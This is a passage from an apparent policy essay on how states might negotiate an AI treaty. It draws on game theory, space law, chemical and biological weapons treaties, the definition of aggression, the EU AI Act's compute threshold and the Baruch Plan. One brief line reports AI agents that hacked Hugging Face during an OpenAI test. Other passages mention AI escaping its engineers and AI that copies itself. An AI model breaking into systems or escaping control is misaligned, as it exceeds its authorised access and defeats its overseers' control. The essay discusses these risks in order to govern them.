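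A breach that gives one side a lasting, decisive lead is a more serious problem. If g were a hundred times b, p would have to be above 0.99. Even that may be too low, because a government that is far enough ahead may no longer need its rival's cooperation, and the rival may be too weak to punish it. Smaller steps do not help if a single breach is enough to win.

Whether AI fits this description depends on the act. A government that hid an AI incident would avoid some embarrassment but would hardly gain a permanent advantage. Secretly letting an AI system control a few missiles would probably not give it one either, though it could be catastrophic. Secret work on AI that helps to build its own successors is the most likely to do so, because if each model speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading.

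But the cheater's lead would have to grow faster than the rival could discover the breach and respond. Frequent checks can help, because a government that inspects every month gives a cheater about a month's head start, while one that inspects once a year may give it twelve months. Nobody knows whether a month would ever be enough to put a country permanently ahead.

A false belief could also ruin the bargain. If Beijing became convinced that one secret training run would decide the contest, it would have a reason to cheat and to expect Washington to cheat too. Fear of losing control weakens that reason, because a government gains less from secretly building a system that might escape its own engineers. Wagman relies on this fear when she starts from catastrophe, but it may not restrain a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

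Schelling's argument is therefore a good reason to begin with agreements on incident reports or control over nuclear launch. It gives much less support to a pause on self-improving AI, where a broken promise might matter most.

### The easy cases come first

Critics of case-first drafting can object that states will pick the cases that require them to give up the least. Human control over nuclear launch may be one, since governments have their own reasons for not leaving that decision to a machine. States may also have agreed to the partial nuclear treaties of the 1960s because they gave up little by doing so.

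The argument that easy cases should come first, as Schelling's practice bargains, is only partly convincing, because some easy cases reveal little about the parties. His Red Cross payments are small, but each one costs real money, so the other side learns something about the payer. A government that promises not to do something it never wanted to do shows almost nothing about how it will behave when cheating is tempting. In the calculation, g is close to zero for such a promise, and the government would keep it even if it expected no further cooperation. Negotiators who want to build trust should look for cases that require a small but real sacrifice. Reporting an incident that embarrasses a leading national company would be a better test than renouncing a weapon that nobody plans to build.

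Easy cases can also become a substitute for hard ones. A government could point to the promises it has kept while continuing the work that frightens its rivals. Small steps can even be a way to avoid restraint. Schelling describes how someone threatened with one large punishment may advance in increments, each too small to trigger it. This is commonly called salami tactics, and *Credible Commitments* discusses how an opponent could use it to erode a Cold War deterrent.

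Negotiators might tie an easy case to a hard one, so that nobody gets the first without the second. But Schelling warns that if the two are tied too closely, a government that shows interest in the easy case will seem overeager for the whole settlement. It may then avoid talks on the easy case too, and the two sides lose their chance to practise negotiating.

The objection is still a fair warning about what governments will choose, but it is a weaker argument for starting with a principle, because a government that avoids burdensome cases can also interpret a general duty in the way that burdens it least.

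### From one case to the next

Another objection is that nobody can extend a rule to a new case without deciding which features of the old case matter. Beauchamp argues that this decision already requires a principle. Suppose a doctor learns that one person will die without another's bone marrow. Further facts cannot establish that the second person ought to donate unless the doctor also has a premise about what people owe each other. Beauchamp adds that casuistry declined after 1650, when it became clear that rival casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions.

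The same thing could happen to a launch ban. Its members might have to decide whether to extend it to AI systems that can shut down another country's power grid. The two cases look similar if members banned AI launches because a machine might act on a false alarm before anyone could stop it, but less similar if they did so because only a human being should decide to kill on such a scale. Governments that had never discussed their reasons would only then discover that they disagreed, and the agreement would prove as brittle as Stix and Maas feared.

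Defenders of cases can answer that the agreements Sunstein describes can include shared reasons that are narrow and low-level. Governments could record that they banned AI launches "because nobody could correct a mistaken launch in time". They could then use that reason when they consider the power grid, without committing to a theory of human control. Jonsen himself accepts that maxims guide the judgment of cases, which Beauchamp takes as an admission that casuists rely on principles. Beauchamp has a point, but a modest maxim written down after settling one case is much easier to negotiate than a principle meant to govern all of AI.

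States can also settle a new case without agreeing on how it resembles or differs from earlier ones, which a judge usually has to explain. They can negotiate a rule on power grids because it suits them, whether or not they agree that a power grid is anything like a missile. But unlike a judge, they don't have to decide the case. Until they reach a deal, no rule covers it, and a government that benefits from the gap can keep it open by refusing to agree.

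## What does a general principle add if it is agreed first?

Suppose states had agreed that humans must keep control of AI before anyone proposed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. A government whose AI system could shut down a rival's power grid could then dispute what the rule required, but could not claim that no rule applied. Supporters of principle-first drafting expect a principle to guide states in cases that nobody foresaw, organise the bargaining over details, and give later agreements a shared vocabulary. A principle could do any one of these things without the others. The main objection to all three is that states can sign the same words and mean different things.

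Outer space is a good test case for these claims because states agreed on general principles for it in the 1960s and then wrote more detailed treaties.

### Reading a treaty by its purpose

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble, the opening lines in which states usually explain why they are making the treaty. A principle that appears only in the preamble can therefore still affect what the treaty requires.

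Suppose a party to the nuclear launch ban uses a system that gives an officer only two minutes to object to a launch. The other parties could argue that the officer is not really deciding anything, and their argument would be stronger if the ban's preamble stated that a person must have time to judge every launch.

A treaty's purpose helps an interpreter choose between meanings that the words can bear, but it cannot add a new subject. No preamble would make a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons cover power grids. The drafters would need to include a general clause among the treaty's duties. A principle that states agreed earlier, in a separate political declaration, has even less influence unless the later treaty mentions it. For example, the preamble to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in the text published by the National Security Archive, recalls the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal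 Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963).

A stated principle can give countries grounds to object to a claim that conflicts with it. In March 2024, Colombia ratified the Outer Space Treaty and declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit was part of Colombia. A satellite in this orbit, high above the equator, stays over the same spot on the ground. Article II of the treaty rules out national appropriation of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or "any other means", but Colombia declared that nothing in the treaty contradicted its rights. France and Germany objected in January 2025 and Britain in March, according to a list kept by the UK government. All three said the declaration was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose and did not change Colombia's obligations.

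The three governments could answer an unusual claim in a few lines, without first negotiating a rule about orbits, partly because Article II is a fairly definite prohibition. A bare duty to use space for everyone's benefit would have given them much less to cite. The treaty has no court that could make Colombia accept their reading, so Colombia can be a party and keep its own reading.

This is a good reason to write down a treaty's purpose, but a weaker reason to negotiate it first. A treaty built from a single agreed case also has an object and purpose, and its drafters can wait until the last day of the talks to add a sentence explaining it.

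### A formula before the details

The claim about bargaining is more about the order of negotiation. *The Practical Negotiator* (Zartman and Berman, 1982) divides negotiations into three phases: diagnosis, formula and details. In the diagnosis, the parties recognise that they need a solution and that all of them must agree to it. They then look for a formula, a framework they all find acceptable, and try to establish it. They work out the details last, by applying the formula to the precise points in dispute.

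The other way to bargain is by trading concessions. Suppose one government wants to hear about foreign AI incidents within a day, and another offers to report them within thirty days. They might settle on twelve days. Neither could explain why twelve is the right number, and a twelve-day deadline would be useless against an attack that spreads in hours.

Governments that start with a formula might first agree that each must warn the others while they can still protect themselves. An attack in progress would then require a warning within hours, while a warning about a flaw that engineers found in a laboratory could wait for weeks. The formula also makes concessions easier, because a government that accepts a short deadline for attacks can tell its public that it is applying a shared rule rather than surrendering to a rival.

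But not every principle can serve as a formula. "AI must remain under human control" doesn't help negotiators choose between one day and thirty. A principle that every government readily accepts may well be too vague to guide negotiations. A formula also doesn't have to cover a whole field. The one about warnings covers only incident reports, so governments that start from cases could adopt it too.

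### What the superpowers tried in 1962

The two methods competed at the first talks on space law, held in Geneva in May 1962 by a legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee. The Soviet Union proposed a declaration of nine general principles and an agreement on rescuing astronauts, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962). The United States proposed two narrower texts, one on helping and returning astronauts and spacecraft, the other on liability for accidents. Under the liability text, a country hit by a falling spacecraft could claim compensation without proving that the launching state was at fault.

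Some of the Soviet principles were quite specific. One declared spy satellites incompatible with humanity's aims in space, and another reserved all space activity for states. The United States had spy satellites and private companies that wanted to work in space, so it would have given up a good deal by accepting these principles. The dispute over spying also arose in the narrow Soviet text, which required states to return foreign spacecraft they found, except those carrying equipment to spy on another country.

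The members had agreed to work without voting, so any of them could block a text. Canada's delegate said that nobody had opposed asking a working group to draft an agreement on liability, and that a closer discussion of general principles could wait. The only open disagreement was over how to handle assistance and return, and he asked whether it should also delay the liability agreement. India suggested a compromise in which the subcommittee would endorse one principle on assistance and return and another on liability, and a working party would decide how to carry them out. This was close to Zartman and Berman's sequence, applied to two narrow subjects.

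The session ended without agreement on any proposal. The parent committee also failed to reach agreement in September, according to the United Nations' *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962). Diplomats could hardly have chosen a more sympathetic case than helping a stranded astronaut, but neither starting from that case nor starting from principles had produced agreement.

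In December the General Assembly asked the committee to work on principles, liability and rescue at the same time, in a resolution reprinted by Aerospace Corporation (2021). By then the United States had submitted its own declaration of principles, as the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* recounts. A year later the General Assembly adopted the 1963 Declaration without a vote. A document released by the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, calls it a compromise in which the Soviet side gave up its specific language against spying from space. The governments agreed on principles partly by dropping the one that would have restricted an activity already under way.

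### When vagueness buys time

The governments had agreed to a text that did not mention spy satellites, an issue they had not settled. This is a form of deliberate ambiguity, in which negotiators choose words, or leave a gap, that each side can read in its own way. These negotiators know where they differ, unlike the parties to the brittle agreements that Stix and Maas describe.

Deliberate ambiguity can give the parties time if the disputed situation has not yet arisen and they can cooperate on everything else meanwhile. It is much less useful if the disputed activity is already going on, because the parties are likely to quarrel over it again in the next talks.

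Spying came up again in the talks on rescue. According to a 1965 American delegation report, also released by the NRO, the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, accepted an unconditional duty to rescue astronauts. But he insisted that astronauts and their vehicles be returned only if the launch was judged to have complied with the 1963 Declaration. If an American spy satellite came down in Siberia, Moscow could then judge that its launch had broken the Declaration's principles, and keep it. The Declaration did not ban spying, but Morozov's condition could have restored some of the effect of a ban.

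The Soviet Union had already refused to return spying equipment in its 1962 rescue draft, so the Declaration did not create this dispute. It did give the Soviet side a new legal argument. The American report records a suspicion that the Soviet bloc had instructions to prevent a final agreement on either rescue or liability. Dembling and Arons, who were lawyers at NASA, give a more favourable account in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967). They write that delegates had virtually agreed on the rescue draft by October 1965. Both accounts may be accurate if most articles were finished and the condition on returns was still open. The 1968 Rescue Agreement does not contain Morozov's condition.

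Vagueness worked better for mining on the moon. In 1966, delegates debated the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty for only a few minutes. The Soviet delegate said it ruled out national claims based on any human activity in space. The French delegate said the freedom to "use" outer space meant freedom to exploit it, and mentioned extracting minerals from the moon. Austria and Australia complained that "appropriation" was vague. So if a company dug up lunar ore and sold it, one government could call this a permitted use and another a forbidden appropriation.

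Delegates could leave the question open because nobody was able to mine the moon. A UN committee had concluded in 1959 that extensive exploitation of resources was unlikely soon and did not need priority. States explored space for the next half-century without having to settle the question.

States are now trying to settle whether extracting resources in space counts as national appropriation. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, affirm that it "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*). Jordan became the 63rd signatory this year, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The UN also has a working group on the law of space resources. The United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026) records that Luxembourg supported the group at the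 legal subcommittee's latest session, but that a delegate who spoke of returning America to the moon said no further binding agreements were needed on the fundamental issues.

The time that states gained in 1966 has helped some more than others. The first countries to reach the moon can start mining under their own interpretation of the treaty, and the longer they do so without effective protest, the harder it will be to argue that it forbids mining.

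An AI treaty might not have fifty years, because if states left "human control" undefined for systems not yet built, engineers could build such a system before the first review conference. The undefined phrase would gain states almost nothing for systems already in use. For example, officials who tried to write down the Shenzhen understanding would immediately have to choose between Bessent's broader and narrower versions of it.

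### Shared words in the space treaties

By 1966 both superpowers expected to land people on the moon and wanted rules in place first. In May, President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty. The two governments submitted drafts on the same day in June, and negotiators announced an agreed text on 8 December.

Delegates first discussed whether the treaty should state general principles or specific rules. Some, including Sweden, India, Austria, Italy and Lebanon, wanted to continue with the detailed drafts on rescue and liability. Most of the others preferred to write down as many points of agreement as they could right away and fill in the details later. Morozov assured the doubters that broad articles on rescue and liability would not prejudice the separate agreements.

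The Declaration helped delegates agree on the first three articles of the treaty. Dembling and Arons describe these articles as largely a codification of the Declaration's first four paragraphs, and they found it unsurprising that delegates accepted them without much debate. Governments that had already approved the wording in 1963 had little reason to reopen it.

However, familiar wording was not always clear, and a phrase that works in a declaration may be hard to apply as law. According to the United Nations record of the talks, Britain's delegate said that one sentence taken from the Declaration was "of uncertain effect in its present context". At an earlier meeting, another delegate doubted that calling astronauts "envoys of mankind" could create a legal obligation until someone had established what "envoys" meant.

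The treaty's promise to developing countries was more important. The preamble of the Soviet draft stated that countries should benefit from space whatever their level of development. Developing countries insisted on moving this into the binding text, and it became part of Article I. When the US Senate considered the treaty in 1967, two senators asked whether the article would oblige the United States to make its communications satellites available to everyone. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, replied that the article stated general goals and that sharing particular satellites would need separate agreements. The Senate's foreign relations committee then recorded its understanding that the United States remained free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities, and the United States ratified the article as a statement of goals.

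### Which came first in space?

Several specific measures came before the principles on outer space that states agreed on in 1963. The usual summary leaves these measures out and starts with the principles, which states turned into a treaty in 1967 and then supplemented with agreements on rescue, liability and registration.

| Date | Step | General or specific |
|---|---|---|
| December 1961 | General Assembly resolution applies international law to space, rejects national appropriation and asks states to report launches | Both |
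| August 1963 | Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space | Specific |
| October 1963 | General Assembly resolution calls on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Specific |
| December 1963 | Declaration of Legal Principles | Mostly general |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Mostly general, with a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit |
| 1968 | Rescue Agreement | Specific |
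| 1972 | Liability Convention | Specific |
| 1975 | Registration Convention opens for signature | Specific |
| 1979 | Moon Agreement | Both |

The weapons measures may have made the general principles easier to accept. Dembling and Arons point out that states negotiated the peaceful use of space after they had banned an activity of immense military significance. States give up less by promising to use space for the good of humanity when the most dangerous uses already have their own rules.

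Registration also began in practice, when the United States and the Soviet Union each sent the UN their first list of launches in March 1962, following the 1961 resolution. The General Assembly adopted the Registration Convention more than twelve years later. Governments had been discussing the rescue and liability agreements, in some form, since the first session in Geneva. The principles gave all three subjects a common legal setting, and talks on rescue and liability advanced after 1963. But governments already knew they needed rules on these subjects, so nobody had to derive the subjects from the principles.

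The Moon Agreement is a better test of whether a principle can produce detailed rules on a subject where interests conflict. Delegates worked on it from 1972 to 1979, starting from the Outer Space Treaty. Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration* explains that the agreement repeats and develops that treaty's provisions. The agreement also declares the moon's natural resources to be the common heritage of mankind. Its parties agree to set up an international system for exploiting these resources when exploitation is about to become feasible, partly to share the benefits fairly.

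The 1979 Moon Agreement would have begun to settle who may mine the moon and how other countries would benefit, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had left open. The General Assembly adopted the agreement, but it needed only five ratifications to enter into force and did not get the fifth until 1984. Fewer than twenty states belong to it today, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024 without giving a reason. The Outer Space Treaty has 116 parties, according to Secure World Foundation (2025). Nearly a hundred governments have therefore accepted that space exploration should benefit all countries without accepting the agreement that begins to turn this principle into rules for mining the moon.

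## Should a treaty list what it bans or state a general test?

A ban on "dangerous" AI models might cover exactly the same systems as a ban on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the day states sign it. But a laboratory could check in advance whether its next model would exceed the FLOP limit, while it would have to guess whether somebody might later call the model dangerous. Negotiators have to choose between these two kinds of wording whether they started from an agreed case or from a principle, because either way they have to write down each duty.

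### Deciding before or after the act

Lawyers call a fixed number a rule and a word like "dangerous" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the American legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour. A law that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides what speed was reasonable after somebody has driven.

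A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, since lawmakers have to find out which speed is safe on which road. But it takes less work to apply, because under a standard every driver has to work out what "reasonable" means, and after an accident a judge has to do it again. Which one takes less work overall therefore depends mostly on how often people will need to apply the law.

Suppose that negotiators need 1,000 working days to write a detailed rule and 100 to write a standard. Applying the rule to a case takes one day, and applying the standard takes ten. The rule costs 900 days more at the start and saves nine days each time, so it pays for itself after 100 cases. In general, a rule is cheaper when:

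n > (R − S)/(s − r)

Here n is the number of cases, R and S are the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s are the costs of applying each once. Chemical companies make and ship ingredients every day, so a list of controlled chemicals soon saves more than it cost to write. Naval blockades are rare, so a detailed code on them might never save that much.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. He also treats a law's level of detail as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A standard can depend on a single fact, and a rule can have fifty conditions and exceptions, although critics often complain that rules are crude.

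His analysis assumes that somebody will eventually judge the case. Many treaties have no court that can hear a complaint unless the accused government agrees. Each government then applies the standard to itself and its rivals, and they can keep reaching opposite conclusions indefinitely. In domestic law, the first few judgments make a standard more like a rule, because drivers learn what judges consider reasonable. Without a court, repeated disputes over a treaty may not make its standard any clearer.

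This is a strong reason to put rules in treaties. But treaty rules are unusually hard to write, because a government that dislikes a proposed rule can refuse to join, whereas a parliament can outvote a minority. States have often responded by combining a general test with a list.

### One ban and three lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 members from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons to include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

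Under the test, the same substance can be lawful in one use and a weapon in another. A water company can buy chlorine to disinfect a reservoir. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army releases the gas to hurt people. The test also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Article II also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the claimed purpose, so that inspectors can judge a government's purpose by more than what officials tell them. A government might need a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but that would not explain a hundred tonnes.

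An annex then lists chemicals in three schedules. *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that carries out the treaty, describes how drafters sort the chemicals.

| Schedule | What belongs in it | Example | Peaceful use of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Little or none |
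| 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks, dyes and plastics |
| 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in large commercial quantities | Phosgene | Foams and plastics |

The schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and that inspectors check. They do not define chemical weapons, as the OPCW guide points out. A state breaks the treaty by preparing even an unlisted poison for war, but it may make a listed chemical for a permitted purpose, within the treaty's limits.

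Many entries on the lists cover a whole family of chemicals with the same basic structure, so a chemist usually can't get around the lists by slightly altering a molecule. This is the kind of complicated rule that Kaplow had in mind. Adding a chemical also requires judgment, because the criteria for Schedule 1 include a "high potential" for prohibited use. The treaty still relies on standards, but its drafters arranged for states to argue about them when changing a list so that inspectors would not have to do so at every factory.

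### What the Novichok listing changed

Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks from the 1970s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of poison. A list can only contain what its drafters are willing to name in public, and governments that discovered a dangerous AI capability might be just as reluctant to name it.

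On 4 March 2018, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. That summer, the poison killed Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, after she was exposed to it from a discarded perfume bottle. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of listed chemicals had not changed since 1997 and did not include this Novichok. The attack was still an illegal use of a chemical weapon, because the convention's general test covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

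Britain told the OPCW's executive council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials. Russia rejected the accusation and suggested that Britain use the treaty's formal clarification procedure, but Britain did not. Laboratories working for the OPCW then confirmed that the chemical matched the one Britain had reported. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the laboratories' findings did not use the name "Novichok".

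The laboratories could identify the substance, but that did not show who had used it. The governments were arguing about evidence, and neither a longer list nor a better general test would have settled their dispute.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks, and Russia made a rival proposal. The member states adopted both by consensus in November 2019, after Russia dropped a disputed part of its proposal. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) explains that the changes would take effect for every member 180 days after formal notice, without ratification. They took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury attack.

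From that date, a government that made one of the new chemicals to test protective equipment had to give the OPCW the site's location and a technical description of it. It also had to admit inspectors, report its past and planned work every year, and give notice of transfers to other members, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). It had to declare a new site at least 180 days before work began. Research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year are exempt.

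These duties also had gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that governments did not have to declare sites they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. If the buildings were gone by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare them under the new entries.

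One new entry named only a single compound, so its close chemical relatives remained unlisted. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent of the Novichok type. OPCW laboratories found that it resembled two of the new entries but was not on any schedule. The list was out of date again within three months, but the general test covered this agent, as it had covered the one used in Salisbury.

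Kelle, a former OPCW official, concludes that lists are a limited means of carrying out a general ban. He suggested that members reaffirm and clarify the general test at their 2023 review conference, but they could not agree on a final document. His suggestion matters in practice because officials who spend their careers checking a list may start to treat it as the whole ban, even though the treaty clearly bans more than the list.

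### A general test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, two decades before the chemical treaty. It also has a test based on purpose. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the treaty has no schedules and no inspectorate.

Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Suppose that in one year a government laboratory makes 200 grams of ricin, a toxin from castor beans, for cancer research. Ricin is on Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty, so the government must declare the laboratory and inspectors can visit. Under the biological treaty, the government only has to satisfy itself that the ricin has a peaceful justification. Members exchange some information each year, but no inspector checks it.

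The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge until 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The treaty's general test plainly prohibited the programme, but other governments that suspected a violation had no right to inspect Soviet sites.

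Members spent six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine, which both countries denied. Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten Council members abstained. The vote showed governments' political positions but added almost nothing to what was known about the laboratories.

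The missing list is only part of the explanation. Germs are harder to police than most chemicals because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock, and the same equipment can make vaccines. A determined government can also hide a site even from inspectors who have a list. Still, inspectors can't work out where to go from a ban on "anything without a peaceful justification", whereas a list of chemicals and quantities can identify the factories that have to report.

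### The dispute over aggression

States spent much longer arguing about the word "aggression". The UN Charter of 1945 gives the Security Council the power to act against aggression but does not define it. The Soviet Union proposed a list of aggressive acts at the disarmament conference of 1933 and again at the UN in 1950. Supporters hoped a list would let the world identify an attacker quickly, whatever excuse the attacker gave.

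Britain and the United States long opposed any definition of aggression. The British foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain warned in 1927 that one would be "a trap for the innocent and a signpost for the guilty". If the definition were a list of banned acts, a government planning an attack could look for an act the list left out. Another government might cross a border first to stop an imminent invasion and find that it had committed a listed act. Other states preferred a general formula, but critics thought that too vague to be useful.

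Governments also disagreed about particular cases. Western governments wanted to include sending armed bands into another country. Many newly independent states feared that a powerful neighbour would use such a clause to justify war over a minor raid. The Soviet Union wanted to judge by who fired first, while Western governments gave more weight to intention.

The General Assembly finally adopted a definition without a vote in December 1974. It combines four elements:

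- Article 1 contains a general formula: the use of armed force by one state against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter.
- Article 2 treats the first use of force as initial evidence of aggression, but the Security Council can decide otherwise in the circumstances.
- Article 3 lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands whose attacks are grave enough.
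- Article 4 makes the list open, so the Council can find that other acts are aggression too.

The open list answers part of Chamberlain's objection, since an attacker cannot claim that an unlisted act is automatically allowed. Article 2 answers the rest by letting a state that fired first explain why. But the definition is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, and the Security Council has made little use of it. The definition also leaves the judgment to the Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a finding against itself or an ally.

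Courts found it more useful than the Security Council had. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the passage about armed bands when it ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court copied the formula and all seven acts into that court's statute.

### The European Union's number for AI

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a presumption too. Article 51 sets a general test for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A model falls into the strictest class, "systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act then presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

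A company whose model exceeds the number must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the number in the strict class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Companies with models in this class must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

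The number is cheap to apply, and a company can usually estimate the computation before training starts. But it is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount they need falls by a constant factor k each year, then after t years a model equal to the original 10^25 FLOP model requires:

10^25/k^t FLOP

Nobody knows k precisely, and it may differ between tasks. The table shows the result for two assumed rates.

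| Years after the threshold was set | Computation needed if k = 3 | Computation needed if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |

After two years at the slower rate, a company could match the original model with a ninth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. At the faster rate, it would need only a thirty-sixth. By December 2026, two and a half years after the EU adopted the Act, the equivalent amounts would be about 6.4 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures assume that everyone knows the better methods. If a few leading companies keep them secret, a newcomer will need more computation. The threshold also counts only training, so it doesn't account for any ability that a model gains from spending more computation on each answer.

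The threshold can also become outdated in the opposite direction. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In a few years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might be ordinary, yet its developer would still have to notify the Commission. A much smaller model might by then be able to do everything that worried lawmakers in 2024. It would fall below the compute threshold, and it might not meet the general test either, because better models had appeared.

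Drafters who worry about a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent, should therefore describe that ability directly, because it remains just as dangerous when newer models can do more.

The Commission can revise the number and classify models itself, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A treaty between the United States and China would have no such authority unless the two countries created one. If Washington claimed that a Chinese model had high-impact capabilities and Beijing denied it, the two governments would be in much the same position as Britain and Russia after Salisbury, probably with less physical evidence.

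### What an AI treaty could borrow

The chemical treaty's division between a general test and specific lists would suit AI better than its test of purpose would. Nobody intends to lose control of a model, so a test of purpose could miss that danger. A ban on AI systems "intended" for cyberattacks might not have covered the agents that hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. Quantity also reveals less about purpose in AI than in chemistry. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation, but a very large model can both answer homework questions and look for weaknesses in a power grid. An AI treaty would need a general test that covers what systems can do or actually do, as well as what their makers intend.

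A list of red lines could supply clear examples, as the seven acts do for aggression. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, several members of an expert council suggest some, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves or break into computers. They don't present the list as complete, and they want red lines to be clear and measurable. But they admit that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. The same paragraph of chemistry might teach a student little but give an expert the one step he was missing. Even with such a ban on the list, someone would still have to judge each answer.

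A compute threshold avoids that problem, and some draft treaties include one alongside a general ban. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) combines a limit of 10^24 FLOP with a ban on human-level AI and superintelligence, and calls the limit an imperfect proxy that states should review every year. But governments may treat everything below the limit as permitted, especially if they cannot agree on what "human-level" means.

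They could reduce that danger by using the number only to decide which laboratories must report and admit inspectors, as the chemical schedules do for factories. An outdated number would then lead inspectors to miss a laboratory they should have visited, which is serious, but it would not make a dangerous system legal.

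## What happened when disarmament and counter-terrorism talks tried both ways?

Diplomats have tried to reach both broad and narrow agreements on nuclear weapons, terrorism and reactor accidents. The narrow agreements usually came first, and some of the broad ones never came. This seems to support starting with agreed cases, but governments chose which subjects to treat narrowly, and they often acted just after a crisis.

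### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. That March, American advisers led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public official, completed a plan for the commission to consider. They rejected the simplest option, a ban enforced only by inspection and "similar police-like methods", because they thought it offered no prospect of security, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*.

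Their difficulty was that the same plant could make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would be the sole owner of the dangerous technology, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*. Any government that built its own uranium plant would then be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for.

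In the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the advisers called their report "a place to begin", and the secretary of state repeated the phrase in his foreword. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June, made the plan harder to accept. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working.

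Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and settle the system of control separately. His plan would have required Washington to give up its bombs before it could check whether Moscow was building any, whereas Baruch's would have required Moscow to stop its programme and admit foreign officials while Washington still had bombs.

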